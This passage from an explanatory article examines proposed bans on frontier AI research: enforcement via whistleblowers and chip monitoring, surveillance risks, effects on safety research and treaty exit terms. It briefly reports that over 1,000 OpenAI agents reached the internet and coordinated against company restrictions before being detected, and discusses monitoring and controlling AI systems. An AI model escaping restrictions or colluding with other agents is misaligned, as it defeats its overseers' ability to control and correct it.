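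Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most effective means of finding covert projects, and automated review is the best way to monitor declared ones. Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soon, but several methods of monitoring chips still need a lot of development. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

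### What lies behind the 1–10% estimate

Scher's speculative guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mainly because of deterrence. Most people and companies obey the law, the work would probably become shameful, and investors would withdraw. If 30,000 people do such research today, the remaining effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000 of them. Scher says the figure depends on how credible enforcement is.

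The estimate is easier to believe for listed companies than for governments. A company has shareholders, auditors and staff who can resign, whereas a state that decided to cheat could protect its researchers from prosecution. Even 1% of the research effort before the ban could be a serious project if one government supplied the chips and money.

### When the researchers are AI systems

Most AI research now needs both human experts and compute. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, a secret project will need only compute. That will greatly weaken two of the best ways of catching it, whistleblowing and intelligence gathering. If ten people ran the project instead of 200, the chance of a whistleblower in the earlier example would fall from 87% to about 10%. Intelligence agencies would also have fewer people to watch, and copies of a model are much harder to find than human researchers, especially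 if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. For example, reading a program's working notes doesn't require a warrant. Scher suggests that regulators could let chips run only approved models, or use software to scan all model inputs and outputs. But a government scanning for forbidden research by AI would also be scanning ordinary users' requests, so much of the privacy problem would remain.

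AI companies have trouble monitoring their own systems. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were working together against its restrictions. An outside inspector would usually know less about a company's agents than the company does.

Scher's preferred defence is to stop anyone from building or copying models that can do AI research. An agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research ability. But evaluators can't currently prove that a model lacks an ability. Leading companies also already use AI for a good deal of their research, so by the time a treaty took effect, its enforcers would probably have to control existing models as well as prevent new ones.

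### The effect on safety research

Safety researchers could break these laws without making AI more dangerous. The British draft counts the design of evaluation methods as AI research, so it would forbid work on an autonomous AI that invents safety tests. Researchers who train a model to attack computers to measure how dangerous it could become might be improving one of the four listed abilities. Under the draft, a person charged with intentional development could not use as a defence that the work was meant to produce benefits "of any kind", or that it was part of research for other purposes.

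Supporters can reply that a defence of good intentions would excuse almost everyone, since every AI company says its work benefits humanity. The draft has some safeguards for researchers. The home secretary, who would enforce the law, must publish reasons for believing that the required precautions are no stricter than the threats justify. The home secretary must also set up a scheme for people to report accidental violations without fear of prosecution.

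Registering research plans in advance, as Scher suggests, might help more. Scientists would learn whether a project was legal before starting it, and automated review could be much faster than review by the ethics boards that approve experiments on people. Reviewers would still have to predict what the research might lead to, which officials have struggled to do for gain-of-function experiments.

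A ban on better models would also limit what safety researchers could study. They could still learn a great deal from existing models, which they do not yet understand well, but they could not test whether a safety method still works in a more capable model. They would need to know that before recommending an end to the ban.

### Surveillance and political misuse

Some of the mechanisms would be very intrusive. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices, phone-free secure rooms, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. If the rules covered tens of thousands of people, many of them would have done nothing wrong. The American investigations of scientists with links to China suggest that some would leave the field or the country.

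Scher replies that inspectors could begin with methods that intrude very little, such as whistleblower channels, and let software check most records so that humans look only at suspicious ones. Companies and intelligence agencies already monitor staff who handle secrets. The comparison is fair for employees of frontier labs, most of whom have accepted some security rules, but weaker for academics and independent programmers, who have not. The British draft partly addresses this by keeping inspectors out of private homes, which protects privacy but leaves those homes unchecked.

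A government could also misuse these powers against its opponents. Scher warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. The British draft would let the home secretary order a company to stop an activity for six months and renew the order, even if the company had broken no law. During an inspection, officials could test a company's model and forbid the company from recording the results, which would make an unfair finding hard to challenge.

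The draft does require ministers to consider whether an order is proportionate and to explain any renewal to Parliament. It also allows information from inspections to be used only to enforce the law. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches under a treaty. These protections would be most effective in countries with independent courts and a free press. China would be one of the treaty's two leaders, and researchers there would have little protection if the authorities used a search for some other purpose.

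Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they expect the risk to be greater if AI development continues on its current course, because advanced AI could give a government or company enormous power over everyone else. Their argument is weaker the later such AI would arrive without a ban, since the risks from new surveillance powers would begin immediately.

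### Lost benefits

A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues list this among the treaty's drawbacks, along with losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. The treaty would let people keep using current AI, and Casar says the American bill would not pause all AI systems. He hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from the systems that remain legal.

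Supporters' main reply is that the possible harm is much larger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

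These figures are opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting such an event. But a supporter of a ban can argue from a risk well below 10%, since even a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. That argument works only if the ban would remove much of the risk rather than just postpone it.

### How a ban would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment could end. None set out conditions under which its job would be done. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early, with mixed results. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still refuse to recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

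A good condition for loosening an AI treaty would track the danger from AI and be easy to verify. Finke finds that these aims conflict. It is easy to verify that a fixed period has ended, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Requiring progress in safety research would track the danger better, but governments could argue for years about whether researchers had made enough. Companies would also have a financial interest in persuading whoever decides that the requirement had been met.

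Finke recommends a compromise:

- The agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it.
- Those conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
- If the members can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
- A member may withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

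The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke reasons that if a country outside the treaty started building one, members would need time to respond before it caught up. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI.

If extending the agreement needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to resume development can end the halt by refusing. Finke also warns that companies expecting a fixed end date could spend the last part of the period preparing to expand, which would make the overhang larger. Supporters of an indefinite halt could say that a ban with no expiry date avoids both problems, but Finke argues that countries are less likely to join or obey an agreement that leaves them no way out.

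The current proposals differ in how long their restrictions would last. The British draft has no end date. The Sanders–Casar proposal would ban superintelligence permanently, but its pause on other advanced AI would end once the new department has rules and a review process, even if the underlying safety problems remain unsolved. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed halt to last for decades if necessary. Their conditions for ending it include broad agreement that methods of controlling superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse.

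Finke proposes a treaty that limits training compute. Governments could relax it in small steps by raising the limit. A research ban would be harder to relax gradually. Officials could reopen one area of research at a time, but if a newly legal project produced a dangerous method, they could not take it back from everyone who had learned it.
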